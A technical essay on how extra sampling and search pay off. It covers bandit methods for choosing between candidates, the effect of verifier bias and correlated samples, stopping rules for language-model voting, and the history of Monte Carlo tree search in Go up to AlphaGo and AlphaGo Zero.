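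Now evaluate two candidates n times each. The difference between their averages has variance 2σ²/n, because both averages contribute noise. If their true averages differ by D, that gap equals two standard errors when D = 2√(2σ²/n), which gives

n = 8σ²/D².

If each evaluation is a win (1) or a loss (0), and one candidate wins 51% of the time and the other 49%, the variance of each outcome is about 1/4 and the gap D is 0.02. Each candidate then needs 5,000 evaluations for the better one to have the higher average 97.7% of the time. With a gap of 0.01, the same reliability takes 20,000 evaluations of each.

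Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier proved in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) that, for two arms with normally distributed noise of the same known variance σ², any method that guarantees an error probability of at most δ needs about (8σ²/D²) × ln(1/δ) pulls in total when δ is small. Cutting the risk of error from 1% to 0.01% therefore doubles the number of pulls, and halving the gap D quadruples it.

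### Adding a bias

Suppose the verifier also underrates the better candidate by 3 percentage points, perhaps because it scores short answers too low. That candidate now appears to win 48% of the time, and the worse one 49%.

| Evaluations of each candidate | Chance of picking the better one, no bias | With a bias of 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 61% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 97.7% | 16% |
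| 20,000 | over 99.99% | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0004% |

With this bias, choosing by score is less reliable than a coin toss, which would pick the better candidate half the time, and each extra evaluation makes the choice worse. The bias can't be detected from the scores alone. After 100,000 evaluations, the worse candidate leads by over four standard errors, which looks like overwhelming evidence in its favor.

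The effect of a verifier's bias depends on its size relative to the gap between the candidates. If the verifier underrated the better candidate by only 0.01, the apparent gap would shrink from 0.02 to 0.01. Repeated evaluation would still identify the better candidate, but it would take four times as many evaluations. A bias that shifts both candidates equally doesn't affect the choice. Close candidates are the hardest to rank because they need the most evaluations and a smaller bias is enough to reverse their order.

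### Which candidates to evaluate again

With many candidates, equal treatment is wasteful, because a few evaluations are enough to rule out the poor ones. UCB1, a method from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, calculates an index for each arm and always pulls the arm with the highest one. For scores between 0 and 1, the index of arm j is

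average score + √(2 ln n / n_j),

where n is the total number of pulls so far and n_j is the number for that arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, so an arm can have a high index because it has scored well or because it has had few pulls. Auer and colleagues prove that an arm whose average is D below the best gets at most about 8 ln n / D² pulls on average. Out of a million pulls, an arm that is worse by 0.1 gets at most about 11,000. Go programs later applied the same idea to trees of moves.

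UCB1 is designed for problems where every bad pull counts against the player. When only the final choice matters, it tests the weaker arms too little, as Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010) explain in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*. The probability that it ends with the wrong arm falls only as a power of the number of pulls, whereas methods that explore more can make it fall exponentially.

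One of their alternatives, successive rejects, divides the budget into phases and drops the candidate with the lowest average after each phase. With four candidates and 1,000 evaluations, it evaluates each candidate 158 times and drops the lowest scorer. It then brings the remaining three up to 210 evaluations each, drops another, and brings the last two up to 315 each. An equal split would give every candidate 250. Successive rejects has no settings to tune, while their version of UCB with more exploration works best only if the user knows in advance how hard the problem is.

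They measure this hardness as

H = sum of 1/D_i² over all arms,

where D_i is the distance from arm i to the best arm, or, for the best arm itself, to the runner-up. The number of pulls needed to find the best arm is of the order of H, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of arms. They also prove that a method can't do much better even if it knows every payout distribution and only has to find out which arm has which.

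In one experiment, the best arm won 50% of the time, a second arm 48%, and the other 18 arms 37% each. The first two arms contribute 5,000 to H, and the other 18 contribute about 1,065 in total. An equal split has to sample all 20 arms often enough to separate the top two, which takes a budget on the order of 20/0.02², or 50,000. In all seven such problems, with budgets close to H, successive rejects made clearly fewer errors than an equal split.

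### New candidates or more checking?

A generator can always produce another candidate, so the set of arms is not fixed. At each step, the system can evaluate a new candidate or re-evaluate an old one. Suppose 10% of candidates are correct, a correct one passes any single evaluation 80% of the time, and a wrong one passes 40% of the time, with independent errors. The system has 100 evaluations, divides them equally among its candidates, and submits the one with the most passes, breaking ties at random.

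| Candidates | Evaluations of each | Coverage | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | over 99.99% | 18% |
| 50 | 2 | 99.5% | 31% |
| 20 | 5 | 88% | 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 65% | 58% |
| 5 | 20 | 41% | 41% |

With five candidates, the system nearly always picks out a correct answer if there is one, but usually there isn't. Increasing the pool to 100 makes it almost certain to contain a correct answer, but the system can't find it.

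*Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) shows how the best split depends on the rarity of good candidates when quality varies continuously. The paper describes rarity by a number β, defined so that the chance of a new candidate's average score falling within a small distance ε of the best possible one is roughly proportional to ε^β. If scores are spread evenly up to the maximum, β is 1. If β is 3, candidates within 0.05 of the maximum are eight times as rare as candidates within 0.1.

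Their measure of failure is simple regret, the gap between the best possible average score and that of the chosen candidate. With n evaluations in total, the smallest regret that any method can guarantee shrinks as follows:

- if β is below 2, in proportion to n^(−1/2)
- if β is above 2, in proportion to n^(−1/β), apart from logarithmic factors.

Halving the regret therefore takes four times the budget when β is below 2, but eight times when β is 3 and 16 times when β is 4.

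The split follows from a rough calculation. The best of T candidates is typically within about T^(−1/β) of the maximum, because about one candidate in T falls that close. By the 1/D² rule, distinguishing it from the next-best candidates takes about T^(2/β) evaluations. When β is below 2, this is more than the T evaluations needed to test every candidate once, so most of the evaluations go to comparing the top candidates. Setting T^(2/β) equal to the total number of evaluations, n, gives T = n^(β/2). When β is above 2, testing every candidate once takes more evaluations than comparing the top ones, so the system should draw almost as many candidates as it has evaluations. Carpentier and Valko's method draws about n/ln n.

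With 10,000 evaluations, and ignoring constant factors, that means about 100 candidates averaging 100 evaluations each when β = 1, and about 1,100 candidates averaging nine each when β = 3. In both cases, most candidates get few evaluations and the leaders get many. Users rarely know β, but Carpentier and Valko show that the system can estimate it well enough from about √n of the evaluations.

The problem is easier if the best possible candidate passes every evaluation, as a correct program does when each evaluation runs it on a new random input and checks the output exactly. A single failure then proves that a candidate is faulty. When β is at most 1, the regret can shrink in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes only about twice the budget.

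Two assumptions limit how directly these rates apply to language models. The theory treats a new candidate and a repeated evaluation as taking equal compute, but generating a long solution may take far more than grading it, which favors fewer candidates and more checking. The theory also measures regret by the average score the verifier gives, so if the verifier is biased, a method can reach zero regret and still return a wrong answer.

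### When extra samples repeat the same information

The standard error falls as 1/√n only if the samples are independent. Suppose instead that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum then has n terms of size σ² and n(n − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

An average of independent samples would have the same variance if their number were

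n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the effective number of samples. It can never exceed 1/ρ, however large n becomes.

Bay and Yearick apply the formula to estimates of a model's accuracy on a benchmark. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because they share its difficulty. With the correlation of 0.48 given earlier for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, even 10,000 attempts at one problem give only about as much information as one attempt at each of two problems. If the 128 problems are a random sample from a larger set, one attempt at each estimates the model's accuracy on that set with a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points. Making 10,000 attempts at each reduces the error only to about 2.7 points, the same as making one attempt at each of about 270 problems.

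The formula concerns the precision of an estimate and does not limit selection or coverage, which kept rising on these problems up to 10,000 attempts. Using another small Llama model, Bay and Yearick measured a correlation of about 0.0007 between repeated attempts at a single problem, so those attempts are almost independent.

The formula also connects variance with bias. Suppose a verifier's error on each candidate is the sum of a bias, which differs between candidates but is the same in every grading, and a random part that changes each time. Across candidates, the errors of two gradings then have a correlation equal to the bias's share of the total error variance. If that share is one half, even unlimited gradings of a candidate reduce the error variance only as much as two independent gradings would.

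### Stopping rules for language models

A stopping rule ends the search once the evidence is clear. Komiyama and colleagues propose one for majority voting, as do several other recent papers. In voting, the relevant gap is between the model's two most common answers.

For questions with two possible answers, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *BARS* that under any stopping rule, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the gap between the answers' frequencies. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites a comparison in which the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the gap for voting, but only in proportion to the inverse of the gap for best-of-N with a verifier. Voting requires enough samples to establish which of two answers is more frequent, while best-of-N with a reliable verifier requires only one correct candidate.

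Checking the evidence after every sample also pushes a test designed for a single check above its stated error rate, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. Anytime-valid tests keep the error rate below a chosen level however often the system checks. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives such a test for whether a particular answer is the model's most common one, without needing a list of possible answers. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to votes weighted by a reward model, and criticizes earlier stopping rules for relying on thresholds that users must retune for every model, reward model and benchmark.

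A stopping rule with a guarantee can need more samples than it saves. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a rule with a 5% error level that can't stop before 53 samples, even if they all agree. With a budget of 20 samples, it never stops early. The experiments therefore use a looser rule that can stop after nine samples but lacks the guarantee.

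The figure of 53 comes from that rule's cautious bounds. A simpler rule can do better by checking only once, after five samples, and stopping if they all agree. An answer that isn't the most common one has a probability of at most one half, so the chance that all five samples agree on such an answer is at most 1 in 32, which is within a 5% error level. This rule saves no samples on questions where even one of the five disagrees.

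Liu and colleagues' rule can stop early, use the whole budget, or decline to answer. They tested a version without formal guarantees on Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, it used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight-sample vote, but it declined 18.8% of the questions. On MATH, 82.5% of the answers it gave were correct, but it declined half of the difficult questions.

In best-of-N, another candidate is worth generating if it is likely to improve the best score by enough to justify its cost. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats this as Pandora's box, a classic problem in which each box holds a random prize and costs a fixed amount to open. If the distribution of scores is known, the best policy is to stop at the first score above a threshold τ, chosen so that the average improvement a new draw would bring over τ equals the cost of the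 draw. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a cost of 0.005 per draw, the threshold is 0.9, because a new draw beats 0.9 a tenth of the time, by 0.05 on average, which gives an average improvement of 0.005. The search then takes ten draws on average.

In practice the distribution is unknown, so the method estimates the threshold as it samples and, like UCB1, adds a margin for uncertainty. On two sets of chat prompts, it matched the reward-model scores of ordinary best-of-N with 15–35% fewer candidates, but a high score can still overstate the selected candidate's quality.

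A system answering many questions can also move its budget between them. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) treats each question as an arm and tries to maximize the number answered correctly. Ordinary best-arm methods would not suit this goal because they look for the arms with the highest scores, which here are the easy questions that need no more samples.

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *DynScaling*, instead give priority to questions on which the model's answers disagree. A question's priority is

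u + c√(ln B / b),

where u is the share of its answers that differ from the leading one, b is the budget spent on it so far, B is the total spent on all questions, and c sets the weight of the second term. A question with four matching answers has u = 0, while one with a two-two split has u = 0.5. In tests with two Gemini models on difficult science and mathematics questions, the full method beats other approaches that use no separate verifier, though part of the gain comes from showing the model its earlier answers.

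Disagreement is only a rough guide to where more samples will help. It also stays high when answers are scattered and the correct one is too rare to win a vote, so the method can keep sampling on questions it will never get right.

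## Why did Go programs based on random playouts gain less and less from more search?

Programs that play the board game Go tested these bandit ideas in practice for years. From 2006, the strongest programs judged a position by finishing the game many times with fast, partly random moves and counting how often each side won. Each of these finished games, called playouts, took little compute but gave a very noisy evaluation, and faster computers allowed more of them every year. The programs got stronger, but each doubling of playouts helped less than the one before.

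### Why Go resisted hand-written evaluation

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19×19 but sometimes 9×9. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling its last liberty (an adjacent empty point). Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Chess programs look some moves ahead and then score the position with a formula that relies heavily on counting pieces. Nobody found a comparable formula for Go, and the best ones judged positions about as well as a beginner. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012) explains that a lead in territory is often offset by the opponent's better strategic position, and that a stone can affect the result hundreds of moves later.

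The size of the game is only part of the problem. Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, notes that 9×9 Go has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per turn, yet chess methods failed there too. One reason is that chess programs can stop searching at a quiet position, while most Go positions contain unsettled fights.

A finished game, however, is easy to score. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) describes Gobble, a program that played a few hundred mostly random games from the current position and favored moves that did well on average. Apart from the rules, its only built-in Go knowledge was not to fill in the empty points that keep its own groups alive. On a 9×9 board it reached about 25 kyu, somewhat better than a person who has played a few games (30 to 35 kyu, where lower numbers are stronger).

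Brügmann already described both random and systematic error. If scores vary by 100 points, estimating a move's value to within one point takes about 10,000 games. But even with enough playouts, Brügmann expected the method to play "perfect games against a specified, dumb opponent". In one recorded game, Gobble kept making pointless threats to capture stones, because random opponents often fail to answer them. With more playouts, it would have estimated more precisely how often such threats work against a random opponent, but they would still have been bad moves.

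### How tree search reduces the error

Suppose the opponent has ten replies to a move, nine that lose and one that wins. Against random replies the move succeeds 90% of the time, but against a competent opponent it always fails. Coulom's program Crazy Stone addressed this with Monte Carlo tree search. It kept a tree of the positions near the current one and sent more playouts to the moves that had done best for the player whose turn it was. Once the search finds the opponent's winning reply, most playouts go through it, and the original move's success rate falls toward zero.

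Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, gave the method its best-known form, UCT, which treats every position in the tree as a separate bandit problem. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, divide one simulation into four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then does the same for the opponent, and so on down the tree.
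2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it adds that position.
3. **Playout.** From there, it finishes the game with fast, partly random moves.
4. **Update.** It records the result at every position in the tree that the simulation passed through.

The score in the first step is the UCB1 index described earlier, average result + √(2 ln N / n), where N is now the number of simulations that passed through the position and n is the number of those that continued with this move. A win for the player to move counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The table shows an invented position after 100 simulations.

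| Move | Simulations | Wins | Average | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| C | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The next simulation tries C, which has the worst record but has also been tried the fewest times. If C loses again, its score drops to 1.04 and the following simulation tries B. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most simulations, here A.

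Kocsis and Szepesvári compared UCT with plain playouts on artificial game trees whose best moves they could calculate. As the number of samples grew, plain playouts settled at a substantial error rate, while UCT's error rate kept falling toward zero.

The gain from more search depends on each simulation using the results of earlier ones. In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) compared two versions of the Go program MoGo, each running on 40 machines. In one, the machines shared statistics about three times a second, and in the other they searched separately and pooled results only at the end. The sharing version won 94% of its games against the other on the 19×19 board and 64% on 9×9.

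### A guarantee without a deadline

Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem is that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move tends to zero as the number of simulations grows. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), Shah, Xie and Xu found a gap in the proof. The proof relies on a form of independence that the results at a position don't have, because earlier results determine which moves the search tries next. Shah, Xie and Xu proved convergence for a version of UCT with a larger bonus, proportional to N^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

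Convergence can still take extremely long. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives a one-player example with a chain of D decisions, at each of which the player can stop or continue. Stopping at the first decision gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to zero, but continuing all D times gives 1. Until the search has reached the end once, continuing always looks worse than stopping. The bonus for a neglected move grows only with the logarithm of N, so the number of visits to one decision has to be roughly exponential in the number of visits to the next. Over many decisions, these exponentials are nested inside one another.

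In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected an oversight in the original proof and reached the same conclusion. For D = 16, their inequalities imply that UCT needs more than 10^7,500 simulations to find the best outcome even once. A tree of 16 two-way choices has only 65,536 endings, so trying them all would be easy. They also showed that the number of simulations needed grows doubly exponentially with D under the selection rule later used in AlphaGo, when that rule gives both moves equal prior weight.

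The example was designed to be hard for UCT, and a program could avoid the problem by never revisiting an ending whose value it already knows. But it shows that UCT does badly in positions where a good move looks bad until the search has gone very deep. UCT works best when the average playout result after a move is already a fair indication of the move's true value.

### What four times the samples bought

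The first careful scaling experiment used flat playouts, without a search tree. *Monte Carlo Go Has a Way to Go* (Yoshimoto, Yoshizoe and colleagues, 2006) reports 9×9 games played on up to 128 processors with as many as 2.56 million playouts per move, where 10,000 had previously been considered a practical compromise. In each 200-game match, a program played a copy of itself that had a quarter as many playouts per move.

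They tested three versions. The basic one chose playout moves at random. The second raised the probability of capturing stones to 50% whenever a capture was available. The third also stopped sampling moves that were clearly worse than another move. In all three, the advantage of having four times the playouts shrank as the number of playouts grew. It shrank faster in the two improved versions, where the win rate of the player with more playouts fell to about 55%. With 200 games, that is hard to distinguish from no advantage.

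The version whose playouts favored captures kept beating the basic version when both used the same number of playouts, and its advantage didn't shrink as that number rose. Yoshimoto and colleagues concluded that faster hardware could not keep improving such programs indefinitely, and suggested putting more effort into improving the method.

Another test compared the programs' moves in positions from 58 professional games with the moves the same program chose after 64 million playouts. The moves got closer to those choices as the number of playouts rose, and the improved version got close sooner. But the 64-million-playout choices came from the same kind of playouts and had the same bias, so the test measures how quickly a program approaches the move it would choose with far more playouts, which can still be a bad move.

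### What doubling bought after tree search

Tree search raised the limit, but the gains from more search still shrank. Bourki and colleagues had MoGo play against itself, giving one side twice as many simulations per move. The table shows the win rates and converts them to Elo, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Simulations per move | 9×9 win rate | Elo gain | 19×19 win rate | Elo gain |
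| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, the first doubling in the table produces more than six times the gain of the last, which uses 256 times as many simulations. Someone who had tested only the first three rows might have expected large gains to continue. Bourki and colleagues note that researchers seldom publish experiments with so many simulations because they take a lot of computation, although programs in real games often use more.

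Gains from more search can shrink even if the playouts are unbiased. As random error falls, two copies of a program choose the same move more often, so their matches get closer to even whether that move is right or wrong. Self-play also hides mistakes that both copies make, because neither can exploit them. Separating bias from noise requires testing on positions where the right move is known.

### Capturing races

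Bourki and colleagues found such positions in capturing races, which Go players call semeai. Two neighboring groups are trapped, and the first to lose all its liberties dies. The players take turns filling each other's liberties, so even a beginner can often predict the winner by counting liberties.

In the first position, Black must play in the capturing race. In the second, Black is two liberties ahead and has already won the race, so another move there is wasted. MoGo was run more than 1,000 times on each position. The second decision is easy, but MoGo got worse at it with more search. It avoided the wasted move in 100% of runs with 1,000 simulations, but in only 58% of runs with 30,000.

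A simple calculation shows how playouts misjudge such positions. If Black has eight liberties and White has six, Black can play elsewhere and still win the race every time with correct play. But if each liberty filled in a playout is equally likely to belong to either group, Black wins the race in only 71% of playouts after playing elsewhere, compared with 81% after filling a White liberty. Filling the liberty therefore appears to gain 10 percentage points, although it is unnecessary, and running more playouts makes the estimate of that false gain more precise without correcting it.

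The same model explains the opposite mistake. If both groups have eight liberties, whoever moves first in the race wins it. The playouts show a 60% chance of winning the race after moving first and 40% after letting the opponent move first, but the true values are 100% and 0%. Because the playouts understate this difference, an attractive move elsewhere on the board can easily look better than the one that saves the group.

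This doesn't explain why MoGo did well with 1,000 simulations. One plausible reason is that programs of this kind start with built-in preferences for moves of good shape, which count for less as playout results accumulate. These preferences may have kept MoGo out of the race until the biased playout results outweighed them.

A deeper tree would correct the error by replacing random moves with searched ones, but the race contains too many equivalent sequences. Black can fill six liberties in 720 different orders, and White can play its five moves in 6,720 ways, which gives about 4.8 million sequences with the same outcome. Couëtoux and colleagues explain that the search wastes effort comparing equally good moves and so never gets deep enough to reach the result.

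### Why a tactical solver didn't cure it

An obvious remedy is to give the program a separate solver that works out who wins the race. Bourki and colleagues added one in two ways. The first gave extra imaginary wins to the moves the solver identified as necessary, so that the search would try them more often. The second discarded any playout in which the wrong side won the race and replayed it until the result matched the solver's. The table shows how often each version chose a good move.

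| Version of MoGo | Race must be played, 1,000 simulations | Race already won, 1,000 | Race already won, 30,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 32% | 100% | 58% |
| Extra wins for the solver's moves | 79% | 95% | 51% |
| Contradictory playouts replayed | 24% | 93% | 0% |
| Both changes | 84% | 93% | 54% |

Extra wins helped greatly when Black had to play in the race, but with 30,000 simulations, no version reliably played elsewhere when the race was already decided. Every version ran the same number of simulations, so the solver's speed doesn't explain this failure. Human experts also checked that the accepted playouts agreed with the solver's results.

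Knowing who wins the race isn't enough, because a playout passes the check even if Black used two more stones than necessary to win it. Those stones should have gone elsewhere, so the program still misjudges how the race affects the rest of the board. It didn't win more than half its games against standard MoGo with any of the many settings tried.

The programs also had trouble with several fights going on at once and with threats that a player should save for later, which Couëtoux and colleagues still listed as weaknesses in 2013. A threat with only one good answer gets too high a value, because the average includes all the simulations in which the opponent ignores it. Gobble had the same flaw twenty years earlier.

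### How strong is the case for a limit?

A win rate of 58.5% at 256,000 simulations is still a gain, and none of these experiments showed that Go programs had stopped improving. Couëtoux and colleagues write that more simulations and larger trees make programs stronger, "with no apparent upper limit in complex games such as Go", but they also list positions that programs can't solve with any reasonable amount of extra computing. A program can keep improving in most positions and still fail in a few kinds that a good opponent will exploit.

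Before tree search, the best Go programs ranked around 6 kyu against people on a popular Go server. By late 2013, the program Zen ranked 6 dan there, eleven ranks higher. In 2008, MoGo needed a head start of nine stones to beat a professional on the full board. By 2013, both Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten top-ranked professionals with a head start of four stones. More search doesn't account for all of this progress, because the programs' playouts and knowledge of Go improved at the same time.

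Bourki and colleagues say that extra search generally helps much less against people and other kinds of programs than in self-play. They cite the developer Hideki Kato, whose tree-search program reached a plateau against GNU Go, a program built on hand-written rules, as its simulations increased. They also mention a scaling study with varied opponents in which ratings were still rising at 524,288 simulations, but more and more slowly. Crazy Stone won 25% of its games against GNU Go with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. Each figure comes from 100 games and has a standard error of more than 4 points, so the gain from 8 to 16 minutes could be chance.

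Better playouts were the more promising approach, but stronger playout moves didn't always help. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* gives the example of a fixed rule that finds the best move in 90% of positions. In the other 10%, it makes the same mistake in every simulation. Some randomness keeps the rule from repeating the mistake every time, and it also distinguishes positions that are easy to win from those that require a single precise sequence.

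Developers therefore tried to balance playouts, so that Black's and White's mistakes roughly cancel and the average result matches the position's true value. One method adjusts the playout rules until their averages agree with those of a much deeper search. It worked on small boards and in the program Erica, but other developers reported that it sometimes made their programs weaker. Most strong programs still relied on hand-written patterns and rules, and the playouts of Zen and others came to include more and more of them. In 2013, Couëtoux and colleagues still considered encoding human expertise the main bottleneck.

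## What changed in Go when evaluation was learned?

In October 2015, the program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none on the full board, with no head start. Its developers at Google DeepMind had kept Monte Carlo tree search but added two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that a single-machine version won 494 of its 495 games against other programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov.

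### Learning to suggest moves and judge positions

A policy network gives every legal move in a position a probability. AlphaGo's first policy network learned from about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong players. It was right 57% of the time on positions it hadn't seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. Silver and colleagues then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. This second network used no search and drew its moves from its own probabilities, yet it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

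A value network estimates who will win from a given position. Playouts had estimated the same thing, but with a bias, because both sides played so badly. Playouts by the strong policy network would have been much better, but a network of this kind took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, so a playout of 150 moves would have taken nearly half a second. AlphaGo's fast playout rules needed only 2 microseconds per move. DeepMind therefore played the slow games in advance. The strong policy network played more than 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each game.

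A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as the average of 100 playouts by the strong policy network, and it used 15,000 times less computation. That is about the expected ratio, since 100 playouts of roughly 150 moves each require about 15,000 network evaluations. The value network was also consistently more accurate than the average of 100 fast playouts.

Using only one position per game reduced overfitting. An earlier network was trained on all the positions from 160,000 human games, or about 180 per game. Successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, so, like other correlated samples, they contain much less information than the same number of independent positions. The network memorized the results instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. With one position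 per game, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

### How the networks guide the search

In plain UCT, an untried move has an unlimited bonus, so the program must try all of the roughly 250 legal moves before it can concentrate on any of them. AlphaGo instead gives each move the score

average evaluation + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N and n count the simulations of the position and of the move, as in UCT, and c is a constant, set to 5. Evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. After 100 simulations, an untried move has a bonus of 5 if its probability is 10%, but only 0.05 if its probability is 0.1%. The program will soon try the first move and may never try the second.

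The policy network narrows the search, and the value network lets it stop earlier. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position with the value network, runs one fast playout from it and averages the two results. The program can therefore estimate reasonably well who is winning a fight before the tree reaches the end of it.

The network trained only on human games worked better for suggesting moves than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suspect that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. Good coverage of promising moves helps a search because the search can do the selection itself. The self-play network was still better for generating the value network's training games.

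### Which part made the difference?

Silver and colleagues tested how much of AlphaGo's strength came from the value network by removing parts of the program and having the remaining versions play each other and older programs. Every version had 5 seconds per move on the same machine. In versions without the policy network, a simpler model based on small patterns of stones supplied the move probabilities.

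| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Yes | 1457 |
| No | Yes | No | 1655 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2177 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2416 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |

Adding the policy network to a program that uses only playouts gains 959 points, the largest effect of any single part. Replacing playouts with the value network gains 198 points if the program has no policy network, but loses 239 if it has one. Playouts also contribute more than the value network in the full program, which loses 713 points without playouts and 474 without the value network.

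Silver and colleagues explain that the two kinds of evaluation complement each other. The value network approximates the results of games between strong players, while playouts give exact results for games between weak ones. Because their biases differ, averaging the two can cancel part of the bias, which adding more playouts cannot do.

The table compares versions given equal time, and a fast evaluation can make up for lower accuracy by allowing more simulations, so the table doesn't show which evaluation is more accurate. The ratings are also approximate. The version with the policy network and playouts won 61% of its direct games against the version with both networks and no playouts, although the difference in their ratings predicts about 80%. The rating of 1457 is a low baseline for the older approach, because Crazy Stone, whose playouts contained more hand-written knowledge, rated 1929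 in the same tournament.

### More hardware still bought less and less

Even with the networks, the gains from extra search kept shrinking. The next table shows results for AlphaGo with 2 seconds per move. A search thread is one of several simulations running at the same time, and GPUs are the processors that run the networks.

| Search threads | GPUs | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 2203 |
| 2 | 8 | 2393 |
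| 4 | 8 | 2564 |
| 8 | 8 | 2665 |
| 16 | 8 | 2778 |
| 32 | 8 | 2867 |
| 40 | 8 | 2890 |
| 40, many machines | 176 | 3140 |
| 64, many machines | 280 | 3168 |

The first doubling of threads gained 190 points, and doubling from 16 to 32 gained 89. Going from 176 to 280 GPUs gained 28. The total gain from one thread to 280 GPUs was 965 points, about as much as from adding the policy network to playouts.

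Part of the decline may come from the hardware. Threads on one machine share eight GPUs, and each has to select its next position before the others' results are available, so doubling the threads may not double the useful search.

### AlphaGo Zero puts search inside the training

AlphaGo's networks learned from human games and from self-play without search. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned from its own searches. It started from random play, with no human games, and used a single network that outputs both move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result. Training repeated four steps:

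1. In each position of a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations guided by the current network. The share of simulations that each move receives gives a new set of move probabilities, π.
2. The program draws a move from π and continues to the end of the game. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. It does this by reducing (z − v)² − Σ π ln p, where the sum runs over all moves, plus a small penalty on large parameters.
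4. The updated network guides the searches in the next round of games.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, but the search finds a strong reply to A and spends 70% of its simulations on B. Training then raises B's probability. The next search starts with B as a leading candidate and can use its simulations to look further ahead. Developers now train language models in a somewhat similar way, using filtered samples that the models themselves generated.

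The rules of the game determine z, so the loop does more than reinforce the network's own predictions. As both sides play better, z also becomes a better estimate of the position's true value.

AlphaGo Zero used no playouts. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It used 4 of Google's AI chips, while the older version used 48. This suggests that playouts were so valuable in 2015 because the value network was still fairly weak. With the search and the training games held fixed, two changes to the network's architecture also added about 600 Elo points each.

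A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached 5,185 Elo with 5 seconds of search per move. Its network alone, choosing the most probable move without looking ahead, was rated 3,055. The 2015 AlphaGo, running on 176 GPUs, was rated 3,144 in the same tournament. The new network without search was thus nearly as strong as the 2015 program with search, and adding search still raised its rating by 2,130 points.

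### How much search can training replace?

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training compute and search compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using a method similar to AlphaGo Zero's, and varied their search during play from 1 to 512 positions. On the 9×9 board, a network trained with ten times as much compute played equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search compute, until the search was down to a single position.

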